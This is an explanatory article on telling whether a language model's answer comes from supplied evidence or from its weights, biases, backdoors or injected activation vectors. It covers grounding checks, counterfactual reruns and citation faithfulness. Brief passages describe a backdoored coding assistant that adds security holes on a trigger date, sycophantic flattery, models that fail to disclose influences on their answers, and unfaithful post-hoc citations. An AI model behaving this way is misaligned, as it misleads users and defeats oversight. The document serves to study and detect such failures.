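# Detecting when a model's output is driven by internal state rather than input evidence

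## What it means for an output to come from inside the model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. People who give a model documents, images or search results usually want an answer based on that material. But sometimes the answer comes mainly from a fact in the weights, a habit left over from training, or a change somebody has made to the model's computation while it runs. The wording can be identical in all these cases, so careful reading alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

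For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of its Claude model that showed such an influence at full strength. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge in the fog. The blogger Willison, in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

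The method came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic had published two days earlier. The team recorded the numbers that Claude 3 Sonnet computes halfway through its network. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe those numbers as a short list of active "features" from a dictionary of up to 34 million. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also activated on photographs of the bridge and on text about it in Russian, Greek and Japanese. The team clamped this feature, holding it at ten times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text at every token, whatever the model was reading. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually replies that it is an AI model and has none. With the feature clamped, Anthropic reported, the reply began "I am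 the Golden Gate Bridge".

Reading the conversation would not have revealed the cause. Anthropic had not added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), asked the model to role-play, or fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples). The questions about money and pelicans were unrelated to bridges.

### The question as a contrast

Golden Gate Claude still responded to its prompts. It answered the question about $10 by mentioning a toll, and it wrote a story when asked for a love story. A model that correctly copies a date from a document also needs its weights to find the date and to recognise that the question calls for one. Every output depends on both the input and the weights, so asking which of them an answer came from is not useful. Comparing runs can instead test whether the output changes when the evidence changes, and whether it persists when the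 evidence is absent.

A tester asks the model a question with the original evidence, then with the evidence altered to support a different answer, and then with no evidence. The output is grounded if the model switches to the answer the altered evidence supports. It has an internal driver if the model keeps its original answer, and the case for this is stronger if the model also gives that answer with no evidence.

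The two runs often disagree. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a year, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages given to the model, and asked again. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, they also checked which of the original numbers it could produce without any passages. The answers divide as follows.

| | Follows the edited passages | Repeats the original number |
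|---|---|---|
| Produces the number without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Does not produce it without passages | 199 | 6 |

A model can have information stored without using it for a particular answer. A tester who ran only the version without passages would have attributed 220 answers to memory, but 191 of those changed when the text changed.

Removing evidence can also mislead in the other direction, by making a document that supports the answer seem irrelevant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a document which correctly states that a function works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the document is removed, the model may well give the same answer from its weights. A method that scores documents by the effect of removing them will then rate this one as nearly irrelevant.

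Anyone who can run a model with and without a change to its internal state can also compare the two outputs for the same prompt. Templeton and colleagues did this when they compared Claude's clamped reply about its physical form with its normal one.

### Five internal drivers

Parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in a model's weights, is the most ordinary internal driver. It accounts for the 35 answers in the table that kept the original number after the experimenters had edited every passage. Relying on it is often legitimate. Someone who asks for the capital of Germany and supplies no documents expects an answer from memory. It becomes a problem when the user wanted the answer to come from another source, such as a company's current price list, and the model gave last year's price instead. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026)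 define the test as whether the model relied on the source the user intended. In their experiments, answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, although answering from the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

A bias learned in training pushes answers in one direction across many subjects. A familiar example is sycophancy, in which the model's reply matches the user's beliefs or wishes rather than the truth. Anthropic illustrated it with a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Claude 3 Sonnet normally corrected the claim, but it flattered the user when researchers amplified a feature for sycophantic praise. Because that reply required amplification, the example shows that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did.

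A fixation is narrower. It is a topic, word or stance that keeps turning up where the input gives no reason for it. One example is the recurring mention of goblins and gremlins by OpenAI's models, which *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to training incentives.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose somebody has trained a coding assistant to write sound code except when the prompt contains a certain date, when it adds a security hole. The date is part of the input, but it has no bearing on what good code looks like, so it is not evidence. A tester who deletes the whole prompt header, including the date, will see the output change and may wrongly conclude that the model was responding to evidence. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to vary only the evidence.

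The remaining driver is an injected vector, a direction that somebody adds to the model's internal numbers while it runs. The famous example, Golden Gate Claude, is rather misleading because the effect was so conspicuous. Templeton and colleagues also gave Claude a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output. Claude normally answered 2. When they clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum, Claude answered 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs, even though the code in the prompt contained a multiplication sign. A reader who did not check the code would have noticed nothing odd. Researchers also inject vectors to test whether a model can report that something has changed.

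These categories overlap. The vector in Golden Gate Claude produced a fixation, and a fixation that grew out of training incentives could also count as a bias. Some of the names describe where the cause is located and others describe its effect on the output, which is often all a tester knows.

### Truth, support and origin

An Air Canada chatbot once misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline was held liable. Brink and colleagues use the case to argue that people usually ask whether such a reply is true but not where it came from. If an airline could see where each reply came from, it would know which ones to check against its official policy.

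Three questions about an answer are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the supplied sources support it, and whether it came from those sources. The first requires comparing the answer with the world, and the second requires comparing it with the documents. The third depends on how the model produced the answer, which neither comparison reveals.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. A model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a retrieved document that says so. The answer is true and the source supports it, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a passage that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer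 and citation would be the same if the model had taken "Berlin" from the document. The paper therefore counts a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

A statement can also come from a source that doesn't support it. *ContextCite* (2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and makes a false statement as a result. No source supports the statement, but finding the one the model misread would show what went wrong.

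Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make this distinction by calling a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. Their contributive sources were training documents. *ContextCite* applied the idea to sources in the prompt, and Brink and colleagues use it for the choice between prompt and weights. That last sense of contributive attribution is the one that matters here.

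When researchers measure these properties separately, the scores differ. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, tested a small model on 7,405 questions that each required facts from more than one document. It answered 53.5% correctly, while its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the documents that human annotators had marked as relevant. Part of that gap may reflect strict matching of answer strings, but a good citation clearly did not guarantee a right answer. A citation is also weak evidence of where an answer came from. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the components of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it adds a citation, and found that they depend heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in both the answer and the source.

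### Layers, activations and vectors

Checking an output's origin therefore often means looking inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed between prompts, activations are computed anew for each prompt.

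Much of the work on activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. If that is right, a simple classifier should be able to read the concept off. Such a classifier is a probe, and in its plainest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector at some layer and token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Brink and colleagues trained probes of this sort to estimate whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt.

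A steering vector uses a direction to write where a probe uses it to read:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for a concept or behaviour, α sets the strength, and the later layers use h′ as if the model had computed it unaided. Clamping is a version of the same operation. If a feature has direction d and current value f, holding it at c adds (c − f)d to the residual stream, so the change is largest where the feature would otherwise have been inactive. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the range that the feature reaches in ordinary text to get interesting results, but at around a hundred times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

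Reading a model's internal state can show what the state contains, but establishing that it drives an output requires changing the state and checking whether the output changes. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a sentence to copy and asked it to keep the Golden Gate Bridge in mind as it wrote. The sentence had nothing to do with the bridge. Claude went on copying it while "bridge" and "California" appeared among the topics in a part of its internal state that Anthropic calls the J-Space. The activations held content that neither appeared in the text nor drove it.

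### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a score, and researchers usually measure how well the scores work with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC describes ranking over all possible thresholds, but using a detector means picking one threshold and accepting its false positive rate, the share of clean outputs that it flags. When the condition is rare, even a low rate can make most flags false. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs have an internal driver, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5% flags 45 driven outputs and about 48 clean ones. Abbas and colleagues found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they tested came from memory, depending on the model, and even at its best setting their detector was right in only 45% of the cases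 it flagged.

### Four levels of access

The checks a tester can run depend on how much of the model they can access. Each level in the table also allows everything the levels above it allow.

| Access | What the tester can do | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Read prompts, sources and finished outputs | Grounding checks; counts of recurring topics across many outputs |
| Reruns | Send new or edited prompts | Counterfactual tests; searches for unverbalized biases, factors that shift decisions but go unmentioned in the written reasoning; questions to the model about its own state |
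| Activations | Record the internal vectors as the model runs | Probes; detectors for injected vectors; mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs whose internal process differs from the one behind trusted outputs |
| Weights | Copy, alter and retrain the model | Comparison with a trusted copy; steering and removal of components to test causes |

Customers of a closed model can normally go no further than rerunning it. Its developer has all four levels of access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each token, falls between reruns and activations. The best-performing signals in Abbas and colleagues' comparison need these values both with and without the retrieved passages, and closed frontier models do not expose them.

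Without log-probabilities, a tester has to compare the wording of whole answers. Faizan and Alharthi removed one document at a time and generated the answer again. If the model always picks its most likely next token, a changed answer proves that the document had an effect. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out an effect, since the probabilities may have shifted without altering the words. The method is also slow. Testing ten documents takes eleven runs per question, and Faizan and Alharthi switched this step off for their 7,405-question evaluation.

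Shallower checks are still useful when deeper access is available. Reading a dozen of Golden Gate Claude's answers side by side would have revealed its fixation. But comparing its weights with those of ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet would have shown no difference if Anthropic applied the clamp as in the study, where it changes activations, not weights.

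## Checking the answer against the supplied sources

A grounding check needs only the finished answer and the sources the model received. The checker splits the answer into claims and looks for passages about each one. It then decides whether the sources support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it, and combines the verdicts into a score.

For example, a model's prompt might contain this invented summary of a drug trial: "The trial enrolled 240 adults with migraine. For 12 weeks, half took 50 mg of the drug each day and half took a placebo." The model writes: "The trial enrolled 240 adults and lasted 12 weeks. Patients in the treatment group took 75 mg a day. Migraine is more common in women than in men."

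| Claim | What the source has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 adults | 240 adults | Supported |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Supported |
| The treatment group took 75 mg a day | 50 mg a day | Contradicted |
| Migraine is more common in women than in men | Nothing | Absent |

Two of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 50%. Under a stricter rule that fails any answer with an unsupported claim, it scores zero. The strict rule suits a medical summary, where one wrong dose can do harm, but longer answers are more likely to fail it. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a four-claim answer passes 81% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36%.

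Splitting an answer into claims takes some judgment. "Patients took 75 mg a day" would be a poor claim to check, because half the patients took a placebo. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a citation is attached only to the word "tallest", but the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. An average over claims can also hide whether the most important claim is supported. In another of their examples, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model cites documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for its answer, "three months".

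It is also hard to distinguish claims that the sources contradict from claims that they don't address. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts reviewed 99 verdicts from a language model, split equally between supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. The experts classed only 24 as refuted, compared with the model's 33. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by merging contradicted and unaddressed claims into a single "unsupported" class.

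### Classifiers, language models and span detectors

The older automatic judges are entailment classifiers, small models trained to decide whether one text implies another. The newest similar models are the "decision models" that several companies released in 2026, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a compact trained verifier, includes a prompt that calls for brief reasoning and then YES or NO, using only the facts in the document. The restriction to the document matters because a judge also has parametric knowledge, and might pass the claim about women and migraine simply because it is true.

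The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which tests judges against human labels in eleven datasets. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%.

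In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared two commercial decision models with a general-purpose frontier model on 2,992 of the benchmark's claims. They also tested GauntletScore, a product they sell, which combines all three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
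| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The overall scores are close, and the gap between GauntletScore and the frontier model is within the margin of error, but the types of mistakes differ. The decision models accepted about a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model wrongly rejected a fifth of the supported ones.

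Which mistake does more harm depends on how common unsupported claims are. The largest of the eleven datasets, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson report for this dataset, decision model A correctly flagged about 1,000 claims and wrongly flagged about 1,100. The stricter GauntletScore caught about 150 more unsupported claims but also raised nearly 1,200 more false flags.

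Strict judges tend to reject fair paraphrases, or to refuse a claim because the source lacks a trivial detail. Lenient ones miss a single wrong detail in a long and mostly accurate text, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. In a set of summaries of full-length news articles, 57 contained unsupported material. Decision model A caught only 21 of these, while GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that model A got wrong, and in eight of those the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. That is decent evidence for splitting answers into claims, although AI agents sorted the errors and no person checked the sorting. Simple rules did poorly. For example, a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

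Cheaper judges are only slightly less accurate. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a panel of ten small open-weight judges that scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at roughly 1/64 of the price. Another way to save money is to run a decision model first and send only the claims it is uncertain about to a frontier model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two models tied on accuracy but made different errors, and combining them changed the cost more than the accuracy. Agreement between two cheap judges may be a better sign that a verdict is correct than one judge's confidence. When both of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models were confident that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims.

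Span-level detectors mark the unsupported words inside an answer instead of judging whole claims. In the trial example, such a detector should highlight only "75 mg", which saves a reviewer time. Developers can train and test these detectors on RAGTruth, whose annotators marked hallucinations (here meaning content the source doesn't support) word by word. LLM-AggreFact scores only whole claims, so a good result there doesn't show that a detector marks the right words. Some errors have no obvious place to mark. For example, a summary that swaps the winner and loser of a match may contain only words that appear in the source.

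Judges also improve when given examples of the errors they must detect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language-model judge that receives a pool of hallucinations annotated by people. Developers at Vectara built it because they saw limitations in existing detectors.

### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

The best-known benchmark for whole answers is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from that document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

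*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes the current scoring. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each judge the whole response. A response passes only if every claim in it either has support in the prompt or needs none, so the wrong dose in the migraine example would fail the entire answer. The benchmark averages the two judges' pass rates. The judges also fail evasive answers. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the reply that it "faced challenges" would fail because it is too vague to be useful, even though the prompt supports it.

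In those results, from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was worse at keeping to a document, scoring 69.0%, although it was much better at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%). By 25 March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.17%.

Vectara's leaderboard has figures for newer models and measures how often they add unsupported material when they summarise a document. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Vectara sets a different task from FACTS and uses its own trained classifier as the judge, so these rates don't convert into FACTS scores.

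Small differences in FACTS Grounding scores deserve little weight because the judge models are weak. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 252 rated grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 42 grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses.

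### What an unsupported claim shows

The claim about women and migraine is true, and many readers would find it useful, but it failed the check because it came from outside the document. The FACTS Grounding instructions forbid outside knowledge, so the claim is an error there. In ordinary use, a good assistant may be right to add it, and a tester who treats every unsupported claim as an error will penalise sound background knowledge.

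The wrong dose is harder to interpret. If a longer version of the document mentioned 75 mg for another trial, the model may have misread it, and the error would have come from the input evidence. The dose could also have come from the model's memory of an earlier study or from an injected vector. When Claude answered 3 with its addition feature clamped, a check against the code would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not that the vector caused the error.

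The checker can also wrongly mark a supported claim as absent if it searches a long document and misses the relevant passage. Of the two kinds of failure, absent claims are more useful for finding an internal driver, since a fact that appears nowhere in the input had to come from somewhere else. Even then, the claim may be a legitimate inference that the checker did not recognize.

### Why a supported claim may still come from memory

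A more basic limitation is that a correct answer can pass the check whether the model read the fact in the source or remembered it. A grounding check against the original passages would probably not have flagged the 35 numbers that Abbas and colleagues' model kept repeating after the edits, since those passages contained them.

Some systems add citations after the answer is written, so those citations can't show what the model used to write it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents one such service, which takes a finished answer, a list of facts and a citation threshold. Citations added this way can still help a reader verify a statement. Wallat and colleagues call them unfaithful by design. When a model writes citations along with its answer, they might reflect what it used, but nothing guarantees that they do.

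In one experiment, researchers asked Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They then copied a short cited phrase from each answer onto the end of a different document and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 57% of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was chosen at random.

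The 57% is easy to over-read because it describes one model, and the experiment had no comparison run without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they appended four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

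Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cited the altered passage without the planted words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

A separate search program supplied the same five passages each time. For passages that the model had not cited for the claim, the second term is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The citation moved for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all draw on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth's web passages. The control mattered most when the words were planted in passages that the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted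 citations.

They also tested three search agents built from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None was clearly better at citing, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. One would expect this if the reward never depends on the citation.

Khan and Bhuyan call the moved citations unfaithful, but their experiment measures only how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation. The model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. It may even have used the planted words the second time, since "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a passage about the Joker is weak evidence for the answer. The experiment can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory may cite the best-matching passage and keep citing it when someone plants words elsewhere. So the true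 share of citations that name an unused source could be higher or lower than these figures. Measuring that share requires evidence about the original answer, such as how far its log-probability falls when the cited passage is removed, or a reading of its source from the model's activations, as in Computational Reality Monitoring.

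## Removing or changing the evidence and rerunning the model

A counterfactual test reruns the model with one thing changed. The most common form, leave-one-out ablation, measures how much less likely an answer becomes when one source is missing. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model with all its sources and save the answer.
2. Give the model the same prompt with the saved answer attached, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
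3. Delete one source and repeat step 2 with the same saved answer.
4. Subtract the second total from the first and divide by the number of tokens in the answer.

For a source s and an answer of n tokens, this gives

effect(s) = [log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except s)] / n

The model only has to score an answer that already exists, so each test costs much less than generating a new one.

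The numbers in this illustration are invented. A model quotes a price from a company's price list in a five-token answer with a total log-probability of −2.0. Without the price list, the total falls to −9.5. The effect is 7.5 / 5 = 1.5 per token, and the whole answer is about 1,800 times less likely. In a second case, the model names the capital of Germany in five tokens, and the prompt includes an encyclopedia article that gives the capital. The total starts at −2.0 but falls only to −2.3 without the article, an effect of 0.06 per token, because the model also learned the fact in training.

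Averaging over tokens makes long and short answers comparable, but it can obscure the one token that matters. Abbas and colleagues measured the probability of each claim with all the retrieved passages present, then with none, and compared the two. This comparison distinguished claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages with a mean AUROC of 0.79 across six models when they scored only the disputed number, but only 0.67 when they scored the whole sentence.

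If log-probabilities aren't available, the tester counts how many newly generated answers differ from the original. If the model samples its words at random, the tester needs several answers, because the model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same.

Measuring how closely a source resembles the question takes even less compute, but it is a poor substitute for leave-one-out. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether several measures could tell useful documents from padding. When the padding came from unrelated topics, similarity scores looked almost perfect. When it matched the topic but didn't contain the answer, keyword matching and similarity to the question fell to chance, while the AUROC of leave-one-out fell by only about 0.01. Doubling the number of documents also cut their measure of how much evidence a model used by about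 38%, so a threshold chosen for prompts with five documents won't suit prompts with fifty.

### Testing many sources together

Leave-one-out can miss sources that back each other up. If two documents give the same date, the model can still read it after the tester deletes either one, and both documents score close to zero. The method in *ContextCite* removes random sets of sources instead. It usually treats each sentence as a source and gives each an even chance of removal on every run. It then fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, that predicts the probability p of the original answer from the sources that remain:

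log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 for a source that stays in the prompt and 0 for one the test removes, and each weight w is that source's score. The left side is a probability rescaled so that it can take any value, as a weighted sum can, instead of only values between 0 and 1. LASSO, the fitting procedure, penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero. This works because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. For an answer by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

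Each of the two documents with the same date matters only in the half of the runs where the other is missing, so each gets about half of the full weight. The weights would be the same if the model needed both documents together, for instance to combine a birth date with a date of death. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases because it gives both documents a score near zero in the first and a high score in the second. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues against splitting credit between near-duplicates and scores a source only for what the rest of the prompt can't supply. It also warns that removing the question disrupts almost any answer, so a method that treats the question as one more source may give the question most of the credit.

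Approximations can reduce the computation these tests need. *AttriBoT* (2024) runs some of the tests on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less closely its scores match the original model's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns once how to predict the effects of removal from a model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. It can then score new answers without new removals.

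In a long agent transcript, the most influential source may be something the model wrote itself. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to a record of the cancelled booking, which contained nothing about insurance. The promise actually depended on the agent's own earlier message about eligibility, which had combined the customer's health reason with a field from a database lookup. The paper's method repeats the attribution on each earlier message until it reaches something the model did not write. Across four open-weight models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models wrote the reference answers for this test, and people checked only a sample.

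### When memory and evidence agree

The answer about Germany, like the earlier one about the pandas function, was overdetermined, meaning that the document and the model's memory were each enough to produce it. The small effect of deletion doesn't show that the model ignored the article, because it may have read the capital there and relied on memory only after the tester deleted the article.

Trinh and colleagues created such cases deliberately. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from those documents and three from documents kept out of the training. After fine-tuning, the scores for the same passages shifted downwards under the three methods that track the answer's probability. The passage rankings also changed. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models was between 0.34 and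 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the stored facts.

They also adapted four attribution methods to predict whether each passage came from the training documents. The best was right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the model used the facts in its weights or in the prompt, because the facts from the training documents were in both.

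Abbas and colleagues had the same difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B, their signal had an AUROC of 0.776 over all claims but only 0.651 among claims that the model could also produce from memory. When memory and prompt were both sufficient, the probes of Brink and colleagues classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the prompt, which is some evidence that models use the prompt in these cases.

Deletion can also make a model look more dependent on a document than it is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments on six language models in which placing a passage before a question, even an unrelated passage, displaced the memorized answer in over 60% of cases. If a tester deletes the relevant document and leaves nine irrelevant ones, the model may fail to give an answer it has memorized. The tester can detect this with little extra compute by also asking the question once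 with no documents.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

A tester could edit the article about Germany to name Munich as the capital, rather than delete it. The prompt then conflicts with the model's memory, so an answer of "Munich" indicates that the model used the article, while "Berlin" indicates that it relied on memory. Deletion can't distinguish these cases, because a model that remembers the capital can still answer "Berlin" without the article, even if it used the article when it was there.

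| Where the original answer came from | After deletion | After a false replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The document, and the model doesn't know the fact | Becomes much less likely | Changes to the false value |
| The document, though the model also knows the fact | Stays likely | Usually changes to the false value |
| Memory, though the document also has the fact | Stays likely | Usually stays the same |

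Abbas and colleagues labeled claims as read or remembered by replacing the evidence, and found that deleting it mostly failed to reproduce those labels. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. The surrogate from *ContextCite* reached only 0.507 on the one model they tried it on, even with 64 removals per claim. Because the labels came from replacement, the comparison shows that the two tests disagree, but not which is right. There is still good reason to prefer replacement, because deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, and a well-supported answer can survive that whether it was read or remembered.

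The edit has to change the original value everywhere it appears in the input. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 from the title would be wrongly counted as having used its memory. For between 31% and 95% of the answers first attributed to memory, depending on the model, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

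The edit also has to be believable, in both size and wording. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the original, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away, so a rate of reliance on memory means little without the size of the edit. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and notes that clumsy name substitutions can signal that something is wrong.

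In about a quarter of the cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the false value, the value learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Qwen2.5-7B produced one such answer. This kind of answer is probably the most helpful for a user, but it doesn't fit a test that expects one value or the other.

Even a flawless edit shows only what the model does when its memory and the prompt conflict. In ordinary use they mostly agree, and a model could answer from memory when they agree but from the document when they conflict. The word "usually" in the table reflects this possibility.

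### Training a model to report what it relied on

Someone who receives a single finished answer can't rerun the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could report what a rerun would show. They added a suggestion to each question, such as a user's guess that the answer is X, and asked the model to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none".

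To test whether the suggestion mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model answered X with it but in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model didn't answer X with the suggestion, or still answered X in at least three of the four runs without it. They dropped the case if exactly two of the four runs gave X. The table gives results on 1,708 questions.

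| Model | Credits the suggestion when it was influential | Credits it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven frontier models did better than GPT-5.5. When a suggestion changed their answer, most of the models rarely reported it, while GPT-5 mini reported that suggestions had changed its answer almost regardless of whether they had.

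The training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's reasoning and answer unchanged, rewrites only the last line to match the label from the reruns, and fine-tunes the model on the result. On a smaller test set of 105 questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open-weight models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left Qwen3-8B at chance, so that model's gain came from more than learning the format. Training the model to admit the influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.74 in the reasoning.

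These scores slightly overstate how well the method works. A rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without using a model, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The fairer test uses only answers that match the suggestion, which the rule cannot tell apart. On that test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

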